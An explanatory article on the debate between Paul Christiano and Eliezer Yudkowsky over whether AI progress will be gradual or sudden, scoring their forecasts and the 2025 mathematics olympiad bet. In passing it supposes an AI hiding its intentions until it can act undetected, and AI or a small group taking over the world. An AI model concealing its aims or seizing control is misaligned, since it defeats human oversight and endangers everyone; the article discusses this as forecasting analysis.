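# Continuous or sudden AI progress: how each side's predictions have fared since 2019

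## What did each side say would happen?

AI takeoff is the passage from AI roughly as capable as a person to AI far beyond any person. Researchers who expect a takeoff have argued since the late 2000s about whether it will be gradual or sudden. They disagree mainly about what will happen shortly before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Continuity proponents expect AI to become powerful through many modest steps, with large effects on the world before it surpasses people. Their main proponent is Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Discontinuity proponents, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect a sharp jump in capability near AGI, with little warning in economic figures.

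Whether AI progress is gradual or sudden affects what people worried about AI should do now. Scott Alexander explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a gradual takeoff, people see the change coming and can test systems slightly below human level. Governments have time to act, though the outcome then depends on many companies and states competing in the usual messy way. In a sudden takeoff, transformative AI arrives while most people still think it is decades away. Researchers must have solved alignment beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system controls the process. So the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more sense it makes to work on steering governments and companies rather than on getting every technical detail right in advance.

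### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky first argued a version of this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in blog posts that MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.) Hanson asked readers to imagine a firm, UberTool, that privately improves a set of tools which help to improve one another, until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, and used its own tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team displaced almost nobody. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, not just a few key ideas. He saw no reason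 why a small group of AIs would escape that limit.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop left out the most important step, changing the minds that do the improving. Better software did little to change the brains of the people writing it, but an AI that could rewrite its own code would be changing its own mind, and he doubted that past growth rates would limit how fast it improved.

Hanson expected the first human-like machines to be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning advanced much faster than brain copying, which made his version of the case for gradual progress less relevant, and Christiano took over arguing for it.

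### Christiano's test

Christiano published his essay "Takeoff Speeds" in February 2018. He used "slow takeoff," despite how it sounds, to mean that AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, because weaker systems are already transforming it before superintelligence exists.

Earlier writers had often sorted takeoffs by duration, with "fast" meaning minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, notes that these writers' criteria for when a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Christiano made a prediction that statisticians could in principle check. He expected "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and similarly an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a four-year doubling, at roughly 19%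 growth a year, would be extraordinary. The prediction specifies the order of the doublings but not their dates. When AI Impacts checked it against history, the group interpreted it as requiring the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one begins.

Christiano argued that for most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to make and nearly as useful, so somebody makes it first. He therefore expected very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI. If the incredibly powerful AI could double the economy in a year, the earlier AI might grow it by 50%. He thought the gap between them would probably be years, rather than months or decades, so the strongest systems would arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and most people are already alarmed.

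Christiano expected the pursuit of profit and military advantage to keep AI progress continuous. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AGI capable of taking over the world. He argued that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have raised half as much, trained a system that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Governments seeking a military advantage would have the same reason to build the weaker system first. A sudden jump would require investors and governments to pass up these opportunities.

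Christiano considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his pattern, and he later told Alexander that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### Yudkowsky's reply

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in an online chat, then argued with Christiano. MIRI published the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), on its blog on 22 November. It remains the fullest statement of the disagreement.

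Yudkowsky first objected to Christiano's description of his opponents as expecting growth to accelerate from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30% in between. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% and then everyone to die within seconds. He argued that world output tends to return to its trend whatever people do, and that most of the economy is held back more by the need for permission than by a lack of cleverness. For example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and approval takes up the rest of the time, so an AI that cut the day to an hour wouldn't change the output figures. Only an AI that could bypass bureaucracy altogether would change them, and by then it would be too late for them to serve as a warning.

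He accepted that any powerful AI would have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have even 10% of the impact. He asked where the company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and where the cryptocurrency was that came a year before Bitcoin, used most of the same ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions. These examples are weaker than they look, because online shops and currencies both draw users towards whichever one is already largest, and that alone can leave a rival with nearly identical technology with almost nothing.

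Yudkowsky's comparison with the first nuclear reactor, a pile that physicists built at the University of Chicago, is better. He remarked that an almost-critical pile did exist before the critical one, an hour earlier. In a pile, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new splittings that each one causes. At 0.999 the reaction dies away, while at 1.001, only 0.2% higher, it grows until something stops it. The example shows that a continuous process can have a threshold with very different behaviour on either side, but it is no evidence about whether AI has one.

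Yudkowsky gave several reasons why steady progress in technology might not have a steady impact. He said that AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, contained few new ideas relative to the whole field but still broke the trend in playing strength. An AI that can hide only 95% of its intentions has good reason to wait to act until it can hide them all. And an AI that improves AI may cross a threshold, as a nuclear reactor does when it goes critical. He said these were counterexamples to an inference, and that refuting one would not refute his view. This is logically fair, but it makes his view hard to test.

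Christiano replied that a surge in spending explains the jump in Go, which came when the leading program stopped being one programmer's project and became a large laboratory's. By the time AGI is near, he said, the industry will have invested trillions and used up gains that cheap. He also argued that an earlier system could do almost as well at anything a world-ending system can do. If one system can improve itself explosively in a day, another could have done it in a month, years before.

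Yudkowsky replied that large total spending does not guarantee that anyone has spent much in the right place. The Wright brothers' aircraft accounted for a tiny part of all spending on travel, and the decisive AI might likewise be an odd prototype outside the main work of a trillion-dollar field. Here the two sides have an empirical disagreement about how thoroughly investors search the paths that lead to AGI.

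### Chimpanzees and humans

Both men treated human evolution as the best argument for a jump. Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, but only humans have built nuclear plants. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection had too little time to add many genes, so a modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have opened up a vast range of abilities at once, most of which no ancestor had needed. On this view, if evolution could produce a compact source of general intelligence, AI developers can too.

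Christiano thought the comparison left out what was being selected for. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so large improvements in those skills could remain available until some small change happened to produce them. Companies, he argued, will select AI for usefulness at every step and will not leave such gains unused. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When it finally opens one, sales jump suddenly, but only because its managers had neglected something obvious for years.

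Yudkowsky agreed that deliberate design should change the curve of progress, but not that the curve would therefore be smooth. He asked Christiano to explain how effort turns into ability, and neither had an account that the other accepted. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets the same evolutionary argument against a base rate of large technological discontinuities that appears to be low. Readers can reasonably favor either, because the base rate draws on many technologies but none of them is a mind, while the human case is directly relevant but is only one observation.

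### Why so few forecasts separate them

In the comments beneath the transcript, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected business as usual until the world begins to end sharply, while Christiano expected smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Yudkowsky said both would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines on graphs, so they expected similar things for most of the period before AGI. Christiano thought this was plausible, though he suspected there were real differences. He added that if they agreed about the near future, Yudkowsky could not claim five years later that events had proved him right.

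Christiano had assumed that someone who expects a world-ending AI to appear suddenly should also expect products earning $100 billion a year to appear suddenly. Yudkowsky said in the conversation that he did not expect this, because of regulation and general sluggishness, so the absence of such products would not count against his view. Asked whether ten more years of economically important AI without AGI would surprise him, he said it would mildly, but not too much.

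Christiano made many predictions about the intervening years, while Yudkowsky mostly said that trends might hold or might break. They did find one question on which their odds clearly differed, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

### Timing, smoothness and danger

Arguments about takeoff often conflate when AGI will come, how smoothly it will come, and how dangerous it will be. Someone can expect a sudden jump in 2060, or steady progress that reaches AGI in 2027. Timing still matters somewhat for Christiano's view, because a gradual build-up takes time. He said in 2021 that his prediction would have been wrong if events on the scale of a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's entire energy output, had happened by 2025. But an early date supports Yudkowsky's view only if the intermediate steps are missing.

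Smooth progress can also be fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away. The post discusses a report that the forecaster Tom Davidson wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson measures takeoff by the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He estimates that this will take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a further year. A smooth process will also look sudden on some measures. Alexander imagines an AI whose intelligence triples every year. One year's tripling leads only to a paper in a minor journal, while a later one, from an IQ of 66 to 200, transforms society.

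Whether AI progress is smooth is a separate question from whether it is dangerous, so evidence for smooth progress is not evidence of safety. On the same day as Christiano's essay, Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, published a collection of reasons to expect a jump. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), she thought that a small group or an AI could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, though she considered this less likely. Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which Christiano's four-year doubling comes true, and added that everyone still dies. One commenter objected that the essay was about the rate of progress, not extinction. Another thought Christiano's world might be more frightening, because any plan to prevent disaster would have to deal with constantly changing conditions.

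### Predictions that events can check

Christiano and Yudkowsky made most of these forecasts in the 2021 conversation and the comments beneath it. On the continuity side, Christiano expected that:

- world output would double over four years before it doubled in one, and would very likely grow 10% in some year before any catastrophe;
- AI models would improve fairly smoothly with each doubling in scale, and would move slowly through the range of human performance on many tasks;
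- coding assistants would start below $10 million a year in value and then roughly double it annually;
- spending on AI research would climb from about $10 billion a year towards trillions, making it hard for any developer to pull far ahead;
- the value of machine translation would grow by something like two times a year rather than ten, self-driving cars would be in wide use before AGI, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would lose its large markup;
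- AI would speed up AI research by degrees.

On the discontinuity side, Yudkowsky expected that:

- world output would stay on trend until a sudden end;
- striking abilities might arrive abruptly, with theorem proving a candidate;
- any leap in income would come in lightly regulated products such as coding tools and romantic chatbots, while regulators might still be holding back true self-driving cars when the world ended;
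- the decisive system could be a prototype with no close predecessor that had already earned a fortune.

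## How can loose predictions be scored fairly?

Few of those forecasts came with a probability, and several had no date. Scoring is easy when both sides give numbers, but even then a single event can't settle much.

### Credit in bits

The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one side gave an event divided by the probability the other side gave it. For an AI gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, Christiano settled on 8% and Yudkowsky on 16%, after a negotiation described in the next section. If an AI wins gold, the ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. If none does, Christiano gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%, so the ratio is 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor.

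Factors from separate events multiply, so we take their base-2 logarithms, which add. A factor of 2 is then one bit of credit, a factor of 4 is two bits, and a factor of 1.1 is about 0.14 bits. Christiano announced these stakes in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and the comments beneath it, before the first of the four olympiads.

The stakes are fair to Christiano even though his possible winnings are small. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so he could expect to win far more often, and at these odds it takes between seven and eight questions resolving "no" to cancel one resolving "yes". The main weakness of such a bet is that credit builds up slowly. If the true probability were 8%, Christiano would gain only about 0.04 bits on average, and if it were 16%, Yudkowsky would gain about 0.05. Someone who wins a whole bit on one question may just have been lucky.

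Several bets do better than one. Christiano gave the example of eight events to which he assigned 4% each and Yudkowsky 12%. Each miss earns Christiano 0.96/0.88, about 1.09, and eight misses multiply to a factor of 2. If exactly one event happens, Yudkowsky earns a factor of 3 for it, which the seven misses cut to about 1.6. (Christiano's own quick figure was about 1.5.)

| Events that happen, out of eight | Chance at 4% each | Chance at 12% each | Credit |
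|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 to Christiano |
| Exactly one | 24% | 39% | 1.6 to Yudkowsky |
| Two or more | 4% | 25% | 6.5 to Yudkowsky |

These figures hold only if the events are independent. Eight surprises in AI over the same few years probably wouldn't be, since one new technique or surge of spending could cause several of them. Counting each separately would then give too much credit.

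A bit won on the olympiad question also provides less than a bit of evidence about takeoff. Christiano first told readers who had trusted both men equally to give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if Yudkowsky won. After a commenter objected that neither had put much work into the question, Christiano moved the advice to a footnote and agreed that a much smaller change would be reasonable. He also suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim more than a factor of 2 if an AI won gold. If so, he said, Yudkowsky should name a higher probability beforehand, so that Christiano could gain correspondingly more if no AI won gold, but Yudkowsky kept his probability at 16%.

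### EfficientZero

Most of the disputes between Christiano and Yudkowsky had no odds attached. The best-documented one ran through November 2021, and a later MIRI transcript records it. It concerned EfficientZero, a program that university researchers had trained to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero, an earlier program with related methods, had needed 20 billion frames, or 200 million in a version that reused old frames.

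On 3 November, Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to current AI. To him it looked like a huge jump, in the line of research he considered closest to AGI, on a problem he believed DeepMind had worked hard on.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, noted that the EfficientZero paper reported scores 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best, which seemed large but not crazy. Yudkowsky thought a ratio of scores meant little and wanted to know how many frames the older method would need to reach the same level. Christiano agreed that this was the right measure. Yudkowsky had started from 200 million frames, which allowed a gap of up to 2,000 times. But MuZero had also reached what looked like a higher level of play, and Christiano doubted that anyone had tuned it to learn from so little data. The writer Gwern compared EfficientZero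 with the version of MuZero that reuses old frames, and estimated the gap at about four times.

Christiano then compared that estimate with earlier years. He guessed that methods on this test had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so he considered another fourfold year unremarkable. His guesses imply that methods had been improving by a factor of about 2.8 a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain equals 16 months of progress, and a hundredfold gain would have equaled nearly four and a half years.

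He also explained the gain. The best earlier method, from a small academic group, learned to predict the game in detail but did not search through possible moves, while MuZero searched but predicted less. He thought just combining the two would already have beaten the record. He would have been surprised only if DeepMind had made a comparable effort and failed, in which case he might have given a new project of similar size a 10–20% chance of big progress. During the same conversation, he noticed that DeepMind had just published a very similar method. Another participant, the researcher Beth Barnes, had a DeepMind contact who said the company had tried the key idea before it focused on learning from little data, found that it didn't help, and ignored it for a while.

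On 5 November, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked why the fourfold estimate hadn't led Yudkowsky to withdraw his claim. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault. He had first assumed a gain of between ten and a hundred times, and he agreed that a fourfold gain over two years did not challenge Christiano's view at all.

Three weeks later Christiano asked for credit because the gain looked much smaller than Yudkowsky had believed, DeepMind had matched it, and DeepMind had apparently not cared much about the measure. He said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of these had been true, so he deserved credit when all three were. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and wrote, "you win a Bayes point."

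It is unclear how much the point should count. Nobody had measured the gap. The paper's first author told Yudkowsky that the team had lacked the time and resources to measure it, Gwern had estimated it by extending a line on a graph, and Christiano himself suspected that the gain was more than fourfold. Christiano had said on the first day that MuZero probably wasn't tuned for tiny samples, so he did forecast that part. But he drew up the full list of three only afterwards, and neither man had given odds on any of it.

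Yudkowsky's account of his mistake is useful for judging other AI news. Researchers tend to present results in their most exciting form, so a reader who looks for exciting results will pick the ones most likely to be exaggerated.

### When nothing counts against a view

Yudkowsky's model had allowed the jump without predicting it. Someone who says that trends may hold or break can never be surprised, and without numbers they can count every break as support and ignore every quiet year. Likelihood ratios remove this advantage, because anyone who puts more probability on surprises has to put less on ordinary outcomes. Christiano therefore argued that he should earn some credit every time events looked boring. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that even jerky progress looks slow almost all the time, so in a jerky world Christiano would win a little in most weeks and Yudkowsky would win back more once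 every year or two. Scoring this properly would require a running tally with odds, which the two did not draw up.

Christiano's view has a similar problem. He expected smooth progress where many people are working on something valuable, so his defenders can excuse a jump by saying the field was neglected. One commenter on the transcript objected that this depends on how the field is defined. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but plenty were working on balloons and airships. If a small group one day built transformative AI with a new technique, a defender could say that hardly anyone had been working on it. Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to solar panels, rockets and semiconductors, so if such jumps were common, they should appear in the histories of those technologies.

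In a separate conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, Christiano said it would be a significant strike against his view if DeepMind beat another Google laboratory at machine translation the following year with a tenth of the computing power. He accepted that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, already counted as some evidence against his view because it had improved translation so much.

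Other signs could support only one side. Yudkowsky said he would concede a great victory to Christiano if someone spent $10 trillion training a model, or if fairly good programmers ordinarily earned $20 million a year. He noted that he could not win in these ways himself. Christiano offered a bet on rapid economic growth, but acknowledged that Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world was ending.

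Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for an event that could count in Yudkowsky's favour, and considered a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that such a proof would come before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was over 90%. Yudkowsky would not commit to that, and was confident mainly that the growth would not come first. He gave a proof before the end of the world roughly a 65% chance if AGI was fairly distant and 40% if it was about five years away.

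The proof came in November 2026, with help from AI, when world growth was far below 7%. Yudkowsky gets a factor of 1.2, 2 or 2.7, depending on which of the three numbers counts as his. Neither man had said how much of the work a machine must do for a proof to count as automated, and Christiano had gone on to say that he wouldn't find an automated proof very surprising.

Each man also thought that his own view was the ordinary one and that it fit what was already happening. Yudkowsky imagined pointing out that AI was going from human to superhuman level faster on each successive task. Christiano would then adopt the trend and predict that it would continue, and Yudkowsky would protest that the trend was his own. Both would make the same forecast, so either could later count it as a success.

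### Forecasts in advance

Christiano's answer to this was to bet. Yudkowsky had been saying that events kept surprising people who reasoned like Christiano, and Christiano thought that anyone who believed this should be able to name a future event that would surprise him. He let Yudkowsky choose the subject and was willing to bet on almost anything, preferably in machine learning.

Yudkowsky replied that his view made few claims about the intervening years, because the future is mostly hard to predict. A colleague compared this to spaceflight. Someone could know from physics, long in advance, that people would one day send a probe to the Moon, but not when, or what rockets could do in five years. Christiano did claim to know the path, so Yudkowsky wanted him to publish what he expected over the next five years and take credit if he was right.

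Yudkowsky can reasonably be surer of an outcome than of the route to it, but he then cannot say that events along the route have supported him unless he gave them a higher probability than Christiano did. His proposal also has a gap, because Christiano's forecasts could be judged only against someone else's, and Yudkowsky was not offering any.

As a compromise, Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano choose a basket of performance measures and bet on how many would rise above trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle, but he was nervous about how Christiano would define a break in a trend. He also expected the measures that people were working to improve to stay on trend while losing their connection with real ability. He thought people's own sense of how intelligent a system is would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on.

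Jotto999, a pseudonymous forecaster, made the strictest demand in the May 2022 post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. It compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, never says when, and claims credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argues that to deserve a reputation for forecasting, someone must register forecasts beforehand, give probabilities, and word them so that people will agree on whether the event happened. They must also make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking. Yudkowsky had mocked users of the forecasting site Metaculus for being slow to change their minds, without posting forecasts of his own, and had said he came off better than Hanson in their 2008 debate. Jotto999 did praise him for betting on a related question with the economist Bryan Caplan.

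Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied." Another commenter, Zack Davis, thought language models had plainly refuted Hanson's expectation that AIs would be able to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before they could use ordinary human writing. But Davis agreed that deciding afterwards whose view was "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a forecasting record, because people can rationalize that judgement almost as easily as the view itself.

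Critics can cherry-pick as well. Ben Garfinkel's *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) collects past forecasts by Yudkowsky that look bad. Garfinkel later explained that after reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, he thought the record was worse than he had realized. He acknowledged that the way he found his examples affects how representative they are. Examples gathered to illustrate an impression cannot show how often a forecaster was wrong.

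Few forecasts from the takeoff debate would fully pass Jotto999's test. The olympiad bet comes closest, but it is only one bet. Dropping everything else would throw away real evidence, because a dated statement that one outcome is likelier than another is still informative once the outcome is known. A missing date or unclear meaning is a bigger problem than a missing probability, because it makes it hard to tell whether a forecaster deserves any credit, rather than just how much.

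### Measuring a jump

Many of the disputes are about whether progress broke its trend, meaning that a gain was much larger than the earlier rate would have produced. AI Impacts measures this in years. Its researchers use past records to work out how fast some quantity had been improving, then calculate how many years the new gain would have taken at that rate.

Christiano applied the same idea to Go in September 2021, using Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. DeepMind's figures put AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, about 3,200 points above a program from 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five years, or 11 years ahead of trend. Some of the gain came from faster hardware during play, and he thought that programs that learn by playing themselves get inflated ratings.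 He had first estimated that DeepMind was about five years ahead, but after this calculation he raised that to seven to nine and then settled on about ten.

The result depends on the measure. Christiano had originally measured Go progress in stones, the game's unit of handicap, and Yudkowsky worried that someone had searched through the past for a unit that made the progress look predictable. Christiano pointed out that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That answers the worry in this case, but somebody can find a smooth graph after almost any event. Christiano predicted that after the next AlphaGo, he would say it fitted the deep learning trend when traced backwards, and Yudkowsky would say nobody had been measuring that trend at the time. They would have a similar argument about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

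Whether a result counts as a jump also depends on the shape assumed for the old trend. Chess ratings have risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, while ship sizes have grown by a roughly constant percentage. Fitting the wrong kind of line can create an apparent jump or hide a real one. AI Impacts found ten large, well-supported jumps in 38 trends, but its researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the figures do not show how common jumps are.

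Some of the jumps they found were in things that hardly mattered. In the First World War, the German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 40 kilometres high, some six times the previous record for a man-made object, but it achieved little militarily. Similarly, a jump in an AI test score does not necessarily mean a jump in anything people want from AI.

### Tests and verdicts

Three questions decide whether a forecast can earn anyone credit:

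- **Did someone say it in advance?** The statement must predate the outcome and be clear enough that both sides would recognize the event.
- **Did the two sides differ?** Saying that something could happen is weaker than expecting it, and it earns less when the thing happens. If both sides were going to extend the same line on the same graph, neither gains when the line continues.
- **Has it resolved?** The deadline must have passed or the deciding event must have happened by December 2026.

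Each group of forecasts then receives one of four verdicts:

- **Favours continuity:** the forecasts pass all three tests, and continuity proponents had given what happened the higher probability.
- **Favours discontinuity:** the forecasts pass all three tests, and discontinuity proponents had given what happened the higher probability.
- **Does not separate the two:** the outcome is known, but both sides expected much the same thing, or neither had said anything definite enough beforehand.
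- **Not yet resolved:** the deciding event or deadline is still to come.

The first two verdicts show which side gets credit, but they show how much only where both sides stated odds. A pre-AGI year without sudden jumps counts for continuity proponents only if Yudkowsky had thought it noticeably less likely than Christiano did, and for many of the trends they discussed he had not.

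## Who won the bet on the mathematics olympiad?

Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly enough for a gold medal, and Christiano confirmed the result. Christiano had put the chance of this at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%, so Yudkowsky earned one bit of credit. The result is harder to interpret as evidence about takeoff, because an early gold medal could come from fast, smooth progress as easily as from a jump.

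### How the olympiad became the bet

Each country sends up to six school students to the olympiad every year. On each of two days, the students have four and a half hours to write full proofs for three problems. Graders mark each problem from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42, and they give partial credit sparingly. Roughly the top 8% of students win gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze, so the score needed for gold depends on how well the students do. In three of the ten years before 2025, four complete solutions were enough for gold, and in the other seven it took five, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each day's problems usually go from easy to medium to hard, so problems 3 and 6 are normally the hardest.

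In the comments beneath their 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky suggested that he might be more optimistic than Christiano about AI theorem proving, and asked what Christiano thought AI would still be unable to do in that area within five years. Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold, and called it significantly more than five years away, based on a rough extrapolation from a few early results. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by a run of startling headlines in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. He suspected that the field needed one key idea, as computer Go had needed the technique behind AlphaGo, and that somebody might already have published it.

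Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal in 2024 at about 1%, soon raised that to 2%, and gave less than 4% by the end of 2025. A commenter then pointed out that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 8% by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was "at least 16%", and later said he had seen the Metaculus figure and doubled it.

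Christiano then reviewed ten years of olympiad papers and found that he had underestimated how often solving four problems earns a gold medal. He thought a very good theorem prover might have won gold in 2011 or 2015, though probably not in 2013, 2014 or 2016. Within a week of his first guess, and without seeing any new progress in AI, he raised his probability of an AI winning gold to 8%. He kept 4% for a narrower claim, that an AI would solve the single hardest problem at one of the next four olympiads. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (counting and arranging things).

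One commenter wanted a bet on something Yudkowsky thought likely, so that Yudkowsky could also turn out to be badly wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he expected it to be very hard to find anything to which he would give a 75% chance and Christiano 25%.

### Silver in 2024

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the olympiad's six problems, scoring 28 points, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems by hand into a formal language that a computer can check. According to DeepMind, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

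Christiano's terms allowed the translation but not the extra days, and a silver medal would not have counted anyway. He had guessed at perhaps a 20% chance of a bronze or silver, and had said beforehand that Yudkowsky would get no credit for one unless Yudkowsky had made a prediction about it.

AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost none of the students managed. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule picked problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. The rule worked as he had intended. Epoch AI describes the proof of problem 6 as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis that no person would want to write. AlphaProof missed two problems, both combinatorics, and contestants could not make progress on either without understanding some deeper structure.

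### Gold in 2025

The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* tracked the bet. Its traders once put the chance of gold at around 85%, but this had fallen to 40–45% by the eve of the 2025 contest. Shortly before the contest, Christiano listed his conditions for conceding in a post on the market's page. The developers had to finish the system before 15 July, and it had to solve each day's problems within four and a half hours. Only complete solutions counted. A company could not run a hundred different systems and report whichever one won, but he would accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible.

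Christiano also pointed out that Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while he himself had meant an AI built before the contest. He thought he would have given 10% instead of 8% if companies could keep attempting the 2025 problems until December. The difference didn't matter, because AI reached a gold-medal score in July.

OpenAI announced its result first. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, who led the work. OpenAI's model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. It solved problems 1 to 5, scoring 35 points out of 42. Three former medalists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. A few days later, Google announced the same score on the same five problems. The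 olympiad's own graders had marked Google's proofs, and the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score.

The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution about such results. He listed ways to make the same exam far easier for a team of students, such as giving them several days per problem, submitting only the best of their six answers, or withdrawing quietly if none of them succeeded. He declined to comment on any AI result whose methods the company had not disclosed beforehand. His objection matters less for the bet than for comparing AI with students, because Christiano's terms limited the hours but not the computing power, and counted a success by any company. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, was 80% confident that OpenAI's attempt had cost more than $1 million to run.

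Under its rules, the market would resolve to "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. According to a later comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, it did so, "with Paul confirming."

A year later, AI systems solved all six problems. *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), on the Chinese news site 中华网, quotes Dolinar as saying that Huawei's solutions earned 42 points. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, got the same score, as Chen reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

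### Scoring each clause

| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold at an olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | 8% | 16% | Yes, in 2025 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| An AI solves the hardest problem in those years | 4% | No figure | No | None |
| An AI that wins gold solves all six problems | 20% | No figure | No, it solved five | None |

Mowshowitz called the outcome "not super clear cut," because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. Under the rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6, a combinatorics problem that neither company's model solved. Christiano was right about this, but Yudkowsky had never given a probability for it, so their forecasts can't be compared. Even if Yudkowsky had said 12%, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit.

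The third claim could have mattered more. Christiano gave a winning system only a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say at least 50%, since Yudkowsky might expect AI to jump straight past the human level. If Yudkowsky had accepted 50%, the actual result, a winning system that missed at least one problem, would have had a probability of 80% on Christiano's view and 50% on Yudkowsky's. That ratio of 1.6, or about 0.7 bits, would have offset most of Yudkowsky's win. But Yudkowsky never accepted the figure, so it can't count in Christiano's favor.

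In 2022, one reader warned that Christiano's probabilities for AI winning gold and for AI solving the hardest problem were too close together. The reader had won an olympiad silver medal and served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a harder contest. They said a specialized program might score 35 points on the 2015 olympiad while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6, which was combinatorics. In 2025, AI won gold with 35 points and failed the combinatorics in problem 6, though the winners were general language models rather than specialized programs.

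### What Christiano said a loss would mean

Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. The second change treats a gold medal as 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that isn't. By the same arithmetic, four olympiads without a gold would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to about 28%.

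He also said he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. So the 40% and 50% are upper limits on the change he promised.

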